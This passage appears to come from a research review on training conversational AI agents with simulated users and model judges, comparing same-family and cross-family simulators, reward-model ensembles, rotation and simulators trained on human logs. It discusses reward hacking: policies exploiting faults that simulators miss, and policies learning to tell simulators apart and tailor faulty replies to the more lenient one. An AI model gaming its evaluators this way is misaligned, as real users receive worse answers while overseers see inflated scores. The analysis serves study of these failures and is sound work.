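This experiment rules out the claim that a simulator built on the policy's own family must train a worse policy than a strong model from another company. It can't rule out a smaller family effect, because the agent would still gain 3.4 points if MIMESIS's realism added 5.4 and its relation to the agent subtracted 2. Training a Llama agent against the same two simulators would help separate the two effects, because MIMESIS would then be no more closely related to the agent than GPT-5.5 is. Phan and colleagues also trained the Qwen agent against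 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, but used those runs to check the coaching method, not to compare simulators. No people talked to the trained agents, so even the gaps for this one row are unknown.

### Changing the simulator and judge after training

A check that takes less compute keeps the trained policy and replaces only the models that test it. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check at PayPal. Proxy State-Based Evaluation, the method it uses, replaces the shop's database with language models. One model plays the customer and others simulate the agent's tools. Another infers from the conversation and tool calls what the database would now contain, and a judge compares this with the outcome written into the scenario.

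GPT-5 played all of these parts at first. It also acted as the agent in 1,570 training conversations, and the judge passed 1,209 of them. Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on those 1,209, tested it ten times on each of 51 new scenarios, and repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Simulators | Judge | Untrained Qwen | Fine-tuned Qwen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
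| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 65.6% | 77.3% | 11.7 points |
| GPT-5 | Gemini | 53.8% | 71.9% | 18.1 points |
| Gemini | Gemini | 64.6% | 80.0% | 15.4 points |

The gain grew when Gemini replaced GPT-5 as the simulated customer, which is good evidence that the policy did not just learn tricks that work only on GPT-5. The improvement may still be limited to simulated customers, since no people took part and both models played a customer who gives all the requirements at the start and cooperates efficiently. The test would not have detected a leniency that GPT and Gemini share.

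The test is also weak evidence about blind spots between a policy and a related simulator, because no Qwen model played the customer. The fine-tuned policy learned by imitating GPT-5 rather than from its own attempts. Chuang and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen model on its own successful conversations with the GPT-5 customer, but this raised its score only from 65.6% to 67.1%, and they did not repeat that test with Gemini.

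With Gemini as the judge and no other change (the middle row of the table), the success rates of all five agents in the check fell by 5 to 12 points. When Gemini also simulated the customer, the rates rose again by 5 to 11 points. Gemini may have been more willing to pass conversations it had simulated, or it may have played an easier customer. Using GPT-5 to judge the Gemini simulations would help to separate these possibilities, but that combination is missing.

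Chuang and colleagues' results contain one complete two-by-two comparison, but of finished agents rather than policies in training. The GPT-5 agent scored 85.8% when GPT-5 ran the whole test and 86.6% when Gemini did. The Gemini agent scored 76.1% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with Gemini. The contrast for these success rates is −3.2 points, so the agents did slightly worse when their own family tested them. With 51 scenarios, this difference could be due to chance. The similar calculation for *Claw-Eval* gave 3.1 points in the opposite direction.

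None of these studies crosses policy and simulator families in training, and neither do the experiments of Suh, Wu or Liang and their colleagues. Across all of this work, Qwen policies have trained against Qwen and OpenAI simulators, and Llama policies against Llama and OpenAI simulators, but no study has paired Qwen with Llama. People tested some policies from every pairing except Qwen policies with OpenAI simulators. The results can't be combined into a single comparison, because the studies also used different tasks, rewards and measures of success.

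## Does mixing model families correct the shared errors?

A developer who suspects that a shared model family is causing harm can bring in models from other families without waiting for a crossed experiment. There are four ways to do this, and they address different failures.

The simplest correction is to train against a simulator from another model family. If Qwen policies write too many recaps and Qwen simulators ignore them, a Llama simulator might complain. The policy's habits and the simulator's omissions then no longer come from the same base model, but the new simulator has its own errors, and with enough training the policy can learn to exploit them.

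A developer can also pick one of several simulators at random for each conversation. The policy then trains on a wider range of situations, because one simulator's customer may change their mind and another's may leave early. A trick that works on only one simulator also gets less reward.

Alternatively, several models can rate the same finished conversation, with their average or lowest rating used as the reward. This corrects scoring errors but can't add situations missing from the conversation. If the customer never changed their mind, for example, no rater can mark the policy down for handling that badly.

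Finally, the developer can keep one model family out of training and use it only for testing. This doesn't improve the policy, but it can show that the policy's score with its own training simulator is inflated, as it did for the role-play policy of Suh and colleagues. The test becomes less informative if the developer uses it to choose among many versions of the policy, because the chosen version will have been selected partly for suiting that simulator.

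### Combining ratings of a missed fault

In the earlier example, the untrained policy gives a flawed answer F 30% of the time and a sound answer G otherwise. People score F at 0.2 and G at 0.8. One simulator does not detect the fault and scores F at 0.8, while another partly detects it and scores F at 0.5.

If the developer averages these two ratings, F gets 0.65 and G keeps its 0.80. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is −0.15/0.1 = −1.5, so the odds of F fall from 3:7 to about 1:10. F's share drops to about 9%, and the average score from people rises from 0.62 to 0.75. If the developer takes the lower rating instead, F gets 0.5 and almost disappears, which is better still.

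The lowest rating is a poor choice, however, when a simulator penalizes something people like. Suppose a third simulator gives lower ratings to responses with clarifying questions. G contains one and F doesn't, so this simulator scores G at 0.4 and F at 0.8.

| Reward | Score for F | Score for G | F after training | Average score from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that misses the fault | 0.80 | 0.80 | 30% | 0.62 |
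| Average of two simulators | 0.65 | 0.80 | 9% | 0.75 |
| Lower of two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2% | 0.79 |
| Average of three | 0.70 | 0.67 | 37% | 0.58 |
| Lowest of three | 0.50 | 0.40 | 54% | 0.48 |

With the third simulator, both methods make F more common than it was before training. Using the lowest rating increases F more because a single mistaken objection determines the reward.

If every family misses the fault, all the ratings are 0.8, and F stays at 30% of answers however the developer combines them. But a minority of simulators that detect the fault can still reduce F. With nine that miss it and one that rates F as people do, F's average rating is 0.74 and its share falls to 19%. Training harder, with $\beta$ at 0.02, lowers that share to 2%, but also makes the policy exploit any reply that the simulators overrate.

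Rotation gives the same average reward in the long run if the policy behaves the same way with every simulator. With GRPO, all attempts in a group should face the same simulated user. Otherwise, an attempt can score above its group's average just because it got an easy user, and the update will reinforce whatever the policy wrote in that attempt.

### How many independent raters do three models make?

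The benefit of adding raters depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose that $k$ raters make errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$. The error in their average rating then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big]$$

The average of $n$ independent raters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

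$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

In the résumé data of Kim and colleagues, two models of average accuracy from different companies made rating errors that correlated at about 0.65. At that correlation, three models count as 1.3 independent raters and ten count as 1.46. Adding more models can't raise the figure above 1/0.65, or 1.54.

Choosing raters from different companies hardly changes the result. The estimated correlation for two models from one company is 0.67, which makes three of them equivalent to 1.28 independent raters instead of 1.30. Accuracy matters more. Three models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average are equivalent to only 1.21 independent raters, though they may still be the better choice because each makes smaller errors.

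These figures are only a rough guide for simulated users. If the human rating of a résumé was unusual, every model appears to have made the same error, so the true correlation may be lower than 0.65. The formula also describes typical items, but training favors replies that raters overrate, and the raters' errors on those replies may be much more alike.

More fundamentally, a simulated user's main job is to write messages, which can't be averaged as ratings can. If one simulated customer in five changes their mind, the policy has to cope with that in a fifth of its conversations, however alike the other four are. The calculation therefore applies best to combined ratings and is of little use for rotation. It also ignores leniency that is the same for every conversation, which averaging doesn't remove and which inflates any success rate the developer reports, though it doesn't affect training.

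### Reward models with different pretraining

The best evidence on combined ratings comes from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

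All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they differed when one picked the best of several answers and the others scored its choice. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy as the one that picked gave its choice clearly higher scores than those fine-tuned from other copies. Since the copies were otherwise alike, this is direct evidence that reward models with the same pretrained weights share errors. It doesn't show whether a reward model overlooks the faults of a policy built from the same weights.

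Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models in groups of five. In one test, the largest reward models chose among summaries of Reddit posts, and a still larger T5 model compared each choice with a summary from the starting policy. The T5 model preferred a single reward model's choice 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models that shared a pretrained copy raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. How the scores were combined made little difference. Averaging was usually the best method or close to it. Using the lowest of the five scores was generally worse, though it did slightly better with some of the smaller models.

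Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five shared. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers ended up containing lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human preference data had them, and people had chosen and rejected those answers about equally often. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, which made it easy to avoid getting a number wrong. Averaging didn't prevent any of this, much as in the example where every simulator misses F.

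All the reward models were T5 models with the same design, trained on text from the same collection. Five reward models from five companies would differ in more ways and might share fewer of these errors, though the résumé correlations suggest they would still share many.

The experiment also supports reserving one model family for testing. The large T5 evaluator was trained on the same human preference data as the reward models. Google's PaLM 2, which was not, detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse. But in the helpfulness task the policy was a small PaLM 2 model, so the PaLM 2 evaluator was related to the policy. A developer who reserves a family for testing needs to check whether it is related to either the reward models or the policy.

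Much of the later work aims to reduce the computing power that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models, reviews several designs. Some put several small scoring layers on top of one shared model, and some train several LoRA add-ons for it. Others average the weights of separately trained reward models, or use a mixture of experts, in which each input passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the LoRA and weight-averaging studies they cite vary only the fine-tuning. These designs use much less computing power, but they lose the differences in pretraining that helped most in Google's experiment.

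### Several simulated users at once

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, trained restaurant-search assistants with several simulated users and then tested them with people. They took six simulators from earlier research, three rule-based and three built on small neural networks, and made a seventh by fine-tuning an early GPT model. They used four of the seven in training and the other three only in tests. In the table, the simulator scores come from 200 conversations per assistant-simulator pair, and the human scores come from 50 conversations per assistant.

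| Simulator used in training | Success with own simulator | Average success with all seven | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, sentences from templates | 97.5% | 81.4% | 76% |
| Rules, sentences retrieved from a collection | 90.0% | 91.7% | 84% |
| Small neural network | 99.0% | 63.6% | 34% |
| Early GPT | 82.0% | 76.6% | 58% |
| All four, chosen at random | – | 92.4% | 92% |
| All four, difficult ones more often | – | 92.9% | 92% |

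Both assistants trained with rotations did better with people than any assistant trained with a single simulator. But the lead over the best single-simulator assistant was only 46 successes to 42 in 50 conversations each, and the same five people held all of each assistant's conversations, so it could easily be chance. The random-rotation assistant averaged 93.4% and the best single-simulator assistant 92.3% on the three simulators that neither had trained with.

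Rotation's clearer advantage is that it protects a developer who doesn't know which simulator to choose. The assistant trained with the neural network had the highest score of any assistant when each was tested with its own training simulator, but it failed with two-thirds of the people. A developer could also have avoided choosing it by training all four single-simulator assistants and testing each with all seven simulators, because their average scores ranked them in the same order as the tests with people did.

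Liu and colleagues also trained one new simulator on conversations collected from several others, and the assistant trained with it succeeded with people 90% of the time. They considered training an assistant with one simulator after another, but warn that it may forget how to handle the earlier ones.

No assistant shared a base model with its simulator the way two Qwen models do, and the simulators differed in how they worked rather than in which company had pretrained them. The experiment therefore supports using varied simulators in general. Rotating among language models from different companies may well achieve less, because two modern assistant models probably make more similar mistakes than a rule-based program and a neural network do.

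The available evidence on language-model agents is about variety within one model. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen agents on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated customer and a database check as the reward. The runs differed in the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At 0.1, the simulated customer almost always gives its most likely reply, while at 1.0 its replies vary.

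The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned a higher training reward than the agent trained with the more varied one. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the first agent's success in retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. With DeepSeek as the customer, its success held steady throughout. The agent trained with the more varied customer kept its success with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first agent.

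Qwen and DeepSeek are different families, and no model rated the conversations, yet the agent still overfitted, so training with a simulator from another family was not enough in this case. More varied replies from the same simulator helped, and the problem showed up when a model from a third family played the customer. There was only one run at each temperature, so it isn't certain how reliably this happens, and no people took part. *LOGIGEN* suggests simulators built on several different models as future work.

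In its main results, *LOGIGEN* also compares an agent tested with its own training simulator to a model tested with a different one. It reports 79.5% on τ²-bench for its best agent, close to GPT-5's 80.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer for that agent in both training and testing, while GPT-4.1 played the customer for GPT-5.

A developer may not need several models if one simulator is varied enough. Phan and colleagues trained one agent against MIMESIS alone and another against GPT-5.5, and the MIMESIS-trained agent did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators. They did not train an agent against a mixture, so it is unknown whether adding GPT-5.5 to MIMESIS would have helped or hurt.

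### Partners in a cooking game

Researchers studying cooperation between people and game-playing agents met a similar problem earlier and tested the solutions with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each soup they deliver. An agent can learn this game by playing with a copy of itself. The two copies settle into a routine, such as always passing each other on the same side, and score very well together.

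When Carroll and colleagues paired these agents with people, who didn't know the routine, the scores fell far below those the agents reached with their own copies. Agents trained within a small population of other learning agents had the same trouble, since the whole population could settle into shared habits. Agents trained with a model that imitated recorded human play generally did better with people.

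Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with varied artificial partners, without using any recordings of human play. They first trained a set of partner agents separately, each playing with a copy of itself and starting from a different random state, so that different pairs developed different routines. They also saved versions from early and midway through training, which played badly or only moderately well. A new agent then trained with all of these fixed partners. It scored higher with people than agents trained with their own copies or with an imitation of human play, and people preferred it as a partner.

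The partners all came from one training method, much like models from a single family. They varied because they were trained separately and differed in skill. When the researchers left out the less skilled versions, the trained agent did worse with unfamiliar partners. For user simulation, this suggests including simulated customers who are confused or make mistakes, as well as fluent ones built on models from several companies.

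The comparison with language models is limited in two ways. In the game, separate training produces different routines because passing on the left works as well as passing on the right. Separately trained language models may end up more alike, because they start from much the same internet text and are trained as assistants in similar ways. The game also calculates the cooks' shared score, so a partner cannot mislead a cook about how well they have done, whereas a simulated user that also rates the assistant can mislead it with a wrong rating.

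### What mixing costs

The usefulness of a mixture depends on how well its simulators play customers. If one of the simulators in a rotation played them as badly as Phan and colleagues' small off-the-shelf Qwen models did, it would fail good and bad replies alike and mostly add noise.

Giving difficult simulators more of the training time could make this worse. Liu and colleagues' adaptive method chooses simulator $j$ with a probability proportional to

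$$\frac{1}{\hat{x}_j - \tau\, x_{\min}}$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the assistant's success rate with that simulator plus a correction for how rarely the simulator has come up, $x_{\min}$ is its lowest success rate with any simulator, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours the difficult ones. The hardest of their four received 45.1% of the training conversations. It was also the one that had produced the best single-simulator assistant, so the extra time was well spent. Had it been hard because it forgot its own goal, the same formula would have spent nearly half of the training on a broken customer. The developer should therefore check each simulator against human conversations before letting difficulty decide how often to use it.

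A simulator that refuses its role, as Claude Opus 5 did in the persuasion exercise, can leave every attempt in a GRPO group with a score of zero. The policy then gets no training signal from the group, and the computation is wasted. If the developer mixes simulators within a group, a refusal makes the other attempts look better than they are. It is safer to detect refusals and discard those conversations.

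Rotation needs no more simulator messages than ordinary training, so the extra cost comes from hosting several models or using more expensive ones. Combining ratings costs more with each added judge. Suh and colleagues' full training run has about 100,000 conversations and two judges, so it needs about 200,000 ratings. Five judges would need 500,000, but at a correlation of 0.65 they would raise the effective number of judges only from 1.2 to 1.4. Testing with a reserved family is much cheaper because it takes only hundreds or thousands of conversations.

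The policy may also learn to tell the simulators apart by the style of their messages, which it reads before replying. Suppose it can identify which simulator misses F and which half notices it. It can then give F 30% of the time to the first and 2% of the time to the second, an average of 16%, compared with 9% for a policy that treats them alike. Its average reward is also slightly higher, at 0.797 against 0.787, so training reinforces this behaviour. People whose messages resemble those of the simulator that misses F then get F 30% of the time, the same rate as if the developer had used only that simulator.

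If both models rate every conversation, the policy can't tailor its replies to one of them. A developer who rotates the simulators instead can check for tailoring by giving the trained policy the same opening messages with each simulator and counting how often the fault occurs. A large difference in the policy's later replies would be a warning, although some of it could arise because the simulators steer the conversation into different situations. To separate the two causes, the developer can keep the conversation's content fixed and rewrite only the user's messages in each simulator's style.

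## What does training the simulator on human conversations change?

A developer can also keep the base model and train it on human-written messages. Suh et al. and Phan et al. both did this with Qwen models, and the resulting simulators trained Qwen policies well. Studies of how such simulators learn suggest which faults human data can correct and which remain.

### Predicting the user's side

Chatbots learn from example conversations by predicting the assistant's replies. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained models called UserLM to predict the user's messages instead. (Naous later led the work on simulators that write hidden ratings.)

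The training data began as 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, and removing near-duplicates left 384,336. One prompt template had appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations, so a log of "real users" can contain a good deal of automated text. GPT-4o then summarised the user's goal in each conversation without the details, because a simulator needs a goal to be steered towards a task but just repeats the details if it is given all of them.

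Suppose someone asks for a poem, asks for a shorter version, and then leaves. This conversation gives three training examples. The simulator has to predict the opening request from the goal, the second request from the goal and the conversation so far, and finally a marker that ends the conversation. The full training set had about a million examples.

Naous and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, starting from either the pretrained model or the assistant Meta made from it. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models.

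| Measure | Started from pretrained model | Started from assistant | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the wording of the goal | 2.7% | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Score for predicting when the user stops (out of 100) | 63.5 | 57.0 | – |
| AI-text detector's confidence that a person wrote the opening | 80.2% | 56.5% | 90.2% |
| Doesn't slip into the assistant's role | 94.0% | 95.5% | – |
| Keeps its goal when the assistant suggests something else | 94.7% | 97.8% | – |

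Both versions shared the same pretraining and the same human messages, so the differences come from Meta's assistant training. A million human examples didn't fully remove its effect on style. The effect was worse in larger models. The larger simulator predicted people's messages better than the smaller one when both started from pretrained models, but less well when both started from assistants. Suh and colleagues started their human-trained simulator from a Qwen assistant, so a pretrained Qwen model might have worked better.

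The last row comes closest to testing a blind spot. The simulated user asks a question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant says it isn't sure and proposes another topic. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, dropped its question 29% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant did so 22% of the time. Training on human messages reduced this to 5% or less, whether or not the model had first been trained as an assistant, so assistant training did no lasting harm in this test. But the test has no human figure for comparison, and some people would presumably drop the question too.

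The comparison can't reveal a fault that comes from pretraining, because both versions would have it. It is evidence that assistant training causes much of the unnatural style, but the shared base model could still be causing missed complaints.

Naous and colleagues also had the simulators bring maths and programming problems to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% with the larger UserLM. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks. UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in the problem, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in it. The researchers also prevented UserLM from ending the conversation, and they discarded any message of more than 25 words because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem. Real users can paste in a whole problem or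 give up, so some of the 17-point drop may come from these rules.

### A deliberately bad shopping assistant

A simulator may imitate old conversations well and still react wrongly when a policy does something new. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google built a test for this in *ConvApparel*. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with a chatbot and collected 4,146 conversations. In about a fifth of the shopping tasks, the shopper unknowingly used a deliberately bad assistant. They prompted it to misread keywords slightly, pursue unimportant details and insert fun facts, and they limited its product search to part of each item's description. For example, when asked for black heels to wear to a wedding, it remarked that brides in some cultures wear black shoes.

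After each task, the shoppers reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration more often with the bad assistant than with the good one (16% against 6%) and satisfaction less often (23% against 38%).

The researchers then built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which allowed it to get annoyed and leave. The second also saw the three most similar human conversations before writing each message. They fine-tuned the third on the human conversations. For the main test, the second and third simulators had access only to conversations with the good assistant, and then talked to the bad one.

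To compare simulated and human behaviour, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{sim}}(x) - F_{\text{human}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of conversations in which a quantity, such as the number of turns, is at most $x$. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

| Behaviour with the bad assistant | Prompt only | Shown similar conversations | Fine-tuned |
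|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Words written | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Turns with a question | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| Criticism of an item | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |
| Greeting or thanking | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 |

Two groups of people using the good assistant differed from each other by 0.004 to 0.095. The simulator with examples was closer to people than the prompted one on 10 of the 11 behaviours measured, and the fine-tuned simulator was closer on 9. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a blog post also titled *ConvApparel*, describe the prompted simulator as unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant, while the other two became more frustrated and rejected more. All three simulators were Gemini models, so human examples can change how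 a simulator reacts to a fault without a change of model family.

The ranking of the two better simulators is less certain. In the paper's table, the fine-tuned simulator was closer to people on 8 of the 11 behaviours, but in the text the researchers attribute that lead to the other simulator. They also tested a fine-tuned simulator trained on conversations with both assistants. This training should have helped it with the bad assistant, yet it was further from people on 8 behaviours than the fine-tuned simulator trained without the bad assistant's conversations. Chance differences between training runs may explain this.

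Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of bad assistant and left out others, including wordy and repetitive ones. A policy that recaps everything is both wordy and repetitive. A simulator could learn to object when an assistant misunderstands the request but not when it recaps everything.

### Labels that give away the ending

Developers often want to choose what kind of user the simulator plays. They commonly have a language model read each logged conversation to the end and label the user, for example as "easily frustrated", then train the simulator to write messages that fit the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) shows that such a label also contains information about the assistant in that conversation. If the user was frustrated because that assistant was unhelpful, a simulator given the same label will get angry at a new assistant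 that does everything right.

In one example, a shop's assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy item 1 in 80% of the cases where it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half the logged conversations are labeled "bought". A new assistant always recommends item 1, which should raise the purchase rate to 80%. But the simulator picks the label before the assistant speaks, choosing "bought" at the old rate of 50%, and then simulates a customer who matches it. The simulated purchase rate stays at 50%, and the developer sees no improvement.

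The general formula compares how likely the simulator is to produce a conversation $\tau$ with how likely people are to produce it with the same assistant:

$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_b(z \mid H_t)}{P_b(z \mid H_t, y_t)}\right]$$

Here $z$ is a label that the annotator could give the conversation, $H_t$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and $y_t$ is the assistant's reply. $P_b$ is the probability of the label in the old logs. Each fraction compares the label's probability before and after a reply. If replies never affect the label, every fraction is 1 and the simulator is accurate. In the shop, the fraction for a successful sale of item 1 is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and multiplying the true 80% by it gives 50%.

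The goal summaries used for UserLM and by Suh and colleagues may have a mild form of this problem, because a model writes them after reading the whole conversation. Suppose the person in the earlier example asked for a shorter poem only because the chatbot had written forty lines. The summary might give the goal as "a short poem", and the simulator could then ask for a short poem at the start. The policy would never get a complaint about length, so its tendency to write too much unprompted would stay hidden, whichever model family the simulator came from.

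Tennenholtz and colleagues propose describing the user only by traits that exist before the conversation, and updating the user's mood at each turn based on the conversation so far. They tested this with four shopping assistants that were not used to train the simulator. The table shows how often users became frustrated.

| Assistant | People | Simulator told it "ends frustrated" | Simulator with average patience | Simulator with low patience |
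|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Very terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

A developer who wants a less cooperative simulated user should therefore specify what makes the user lose patience instead of telling it to be angry. The simulator told to end the conversation frustrated reacts to all four assistants alike, so a policy trained on its satisfaction would get little signal for improving. The impatient simulator reacts differently to them, though it may still exaggerate, since the researchers didn't have a group of impatient people to compare it with.

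On WildChat, real users complained in 4.1% of conversations, while prompted simulators complained in 1.5% to 2.1%. A simulator that was trained on human conversations and updated its state at each turn complained in 4.3%, though not necessarily about the same things. It was less accurate in other respects, writing highly detailed requests in 21.1% of conversations, compared with 11.5% for people and 11.3% for a simulator trained on the same logs without labels.

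The simulators, the assistants they talked to, the annotator and the main judge were all Gemini models, so the researchers checked whether their findings depended on that family. The Gemini judge had scored how well users matched an assigned profile, giving prompted simulators 0.90 and the real users behind the profiles 0.72, which means the simulators matched their profiles too closely. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the scores were 0.86 and 0.58. The gap grew from 0.18 to 0.28, so a Gemini judge's bias toward Gemini text can't have created it. Tennenholtz and colleagues also report replicating experiments on both data sets with Qwen3 as simulator and annotator. The look-ahead problem comes from the labels, so it should occur in any model family. These checks don't test whether a Qwen simulator is more forgiving of a Qwen policy.

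### What the logs leave out

Human logs only record reactions to the assistants people were using at the time. The WildChat conversations that Suh and colleagues used for training date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the assistants were all GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. If a newer policy has a habit that those chatbots lacked, the logs contain no reactions to it, and the simulator has to rely on what it learned from similar situations or from its earlier training. A shared base model could then matter again, even if human data had corrected the simulator everywhere else. This is a hypothesis, and the *ConvApparel* results are slight evidence against it, since simulators that had seen only a good assistant reacted fairly sensibly to a bad one.

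Errors can also build up as a conversation continues. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, when the label depends on the old assistant and the new one behaves differently, the variance of the simulator's cumulative error over $T$ turns is at least

$$(1+\eta)^T - 1$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest variance that any single turn adds. If $\eta$ is 0.125, the bound is 0.27 after two turns and 0.80 after five. As a rough check, they measured how much the total number of words written by users varied between conversations. With the usual labels, the simulated variance was 1.8 times the human one in two-turn conversations and 4.9 times in five-turn ones, though the second estimate is very uncertain (1.3 to 8.3). A simulator that updated its state at each turn and also read a description of the assistant stayed at about the human level.

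Logs also record when people leave but not whether they were satisfied, and even attentive readers can't infer much of what they thought. In *ConvApparel*, a language model's estimates of satisfaction had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. Human readers did no better (0.16), though they and the model agreed with each other much more (0.58). A simulator that learns its ratings from a model's reading of the logs, as the simulators with hidden ratings did, may therefore learn an observer's opinion of the conversation instead of the user's.

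Sounding human is a different skill from judging as people do, and simulators don't fully do either. UserLM got close to the human score on a general AI-text detector, but Meshi and colleagues trained a detector on their simulators' conversations. It was right 99% of the time and gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A much simpler program that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Changing a simulator's vocabulary could probably improve its score against such a program without making the simulator more likely to object to a recap.

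### Keeping the simulator close to real users

One remedy is to start from a real conversation and simulate only a turn or two, before errors build up. But some faults only become annoying after several turns. If customers tire of the assistant's recaps by the third message, a two-turn simulation from the opening will miss their annoyance. Starting halfway through a logged conversation doesn't solve this, because another assistant wrote the earlier replies and may not have included recaps.

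Developers can also retrain the simulator on new conversations between people and the current policy. Tennenholtz and colleagues tried the cheaper option of letting the simulator read the assistant's instructions. With the terse matchmaker, people wrote 11.7 words per message. A simulator with the usual labels wrote 25.4, and one that read the instructions and updated its state at each turn wrote 11.8. But when reinforcement learning changes a policy's weights, there are no written instructions describing the resulting habits for the simulator to read. The researchers suggest summarising the assistant's observed behaviour instead, but they haven't tested this.

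Neither remedy replaces regular tests with people. These tests can be fairly small if they only need to detect large errors. With the matchmaker, 11.9% of people's conversations contained negative sentiment, compared with 26.8% for the simulator with the usual labels. Detecting a difference that large with 80% probability takes roughly 110 human conversations and as many simulated ones. Participants should also report what they thought of each reply, as the shoppers in *ConvApparel* did, because the transcript alone won't show it. Meshi and Goldman say it is still an open question how closely a simulator must match people to train a good assistant. They propose training shopping assistants with the better simulators and measuring how those assistants do with real customers.
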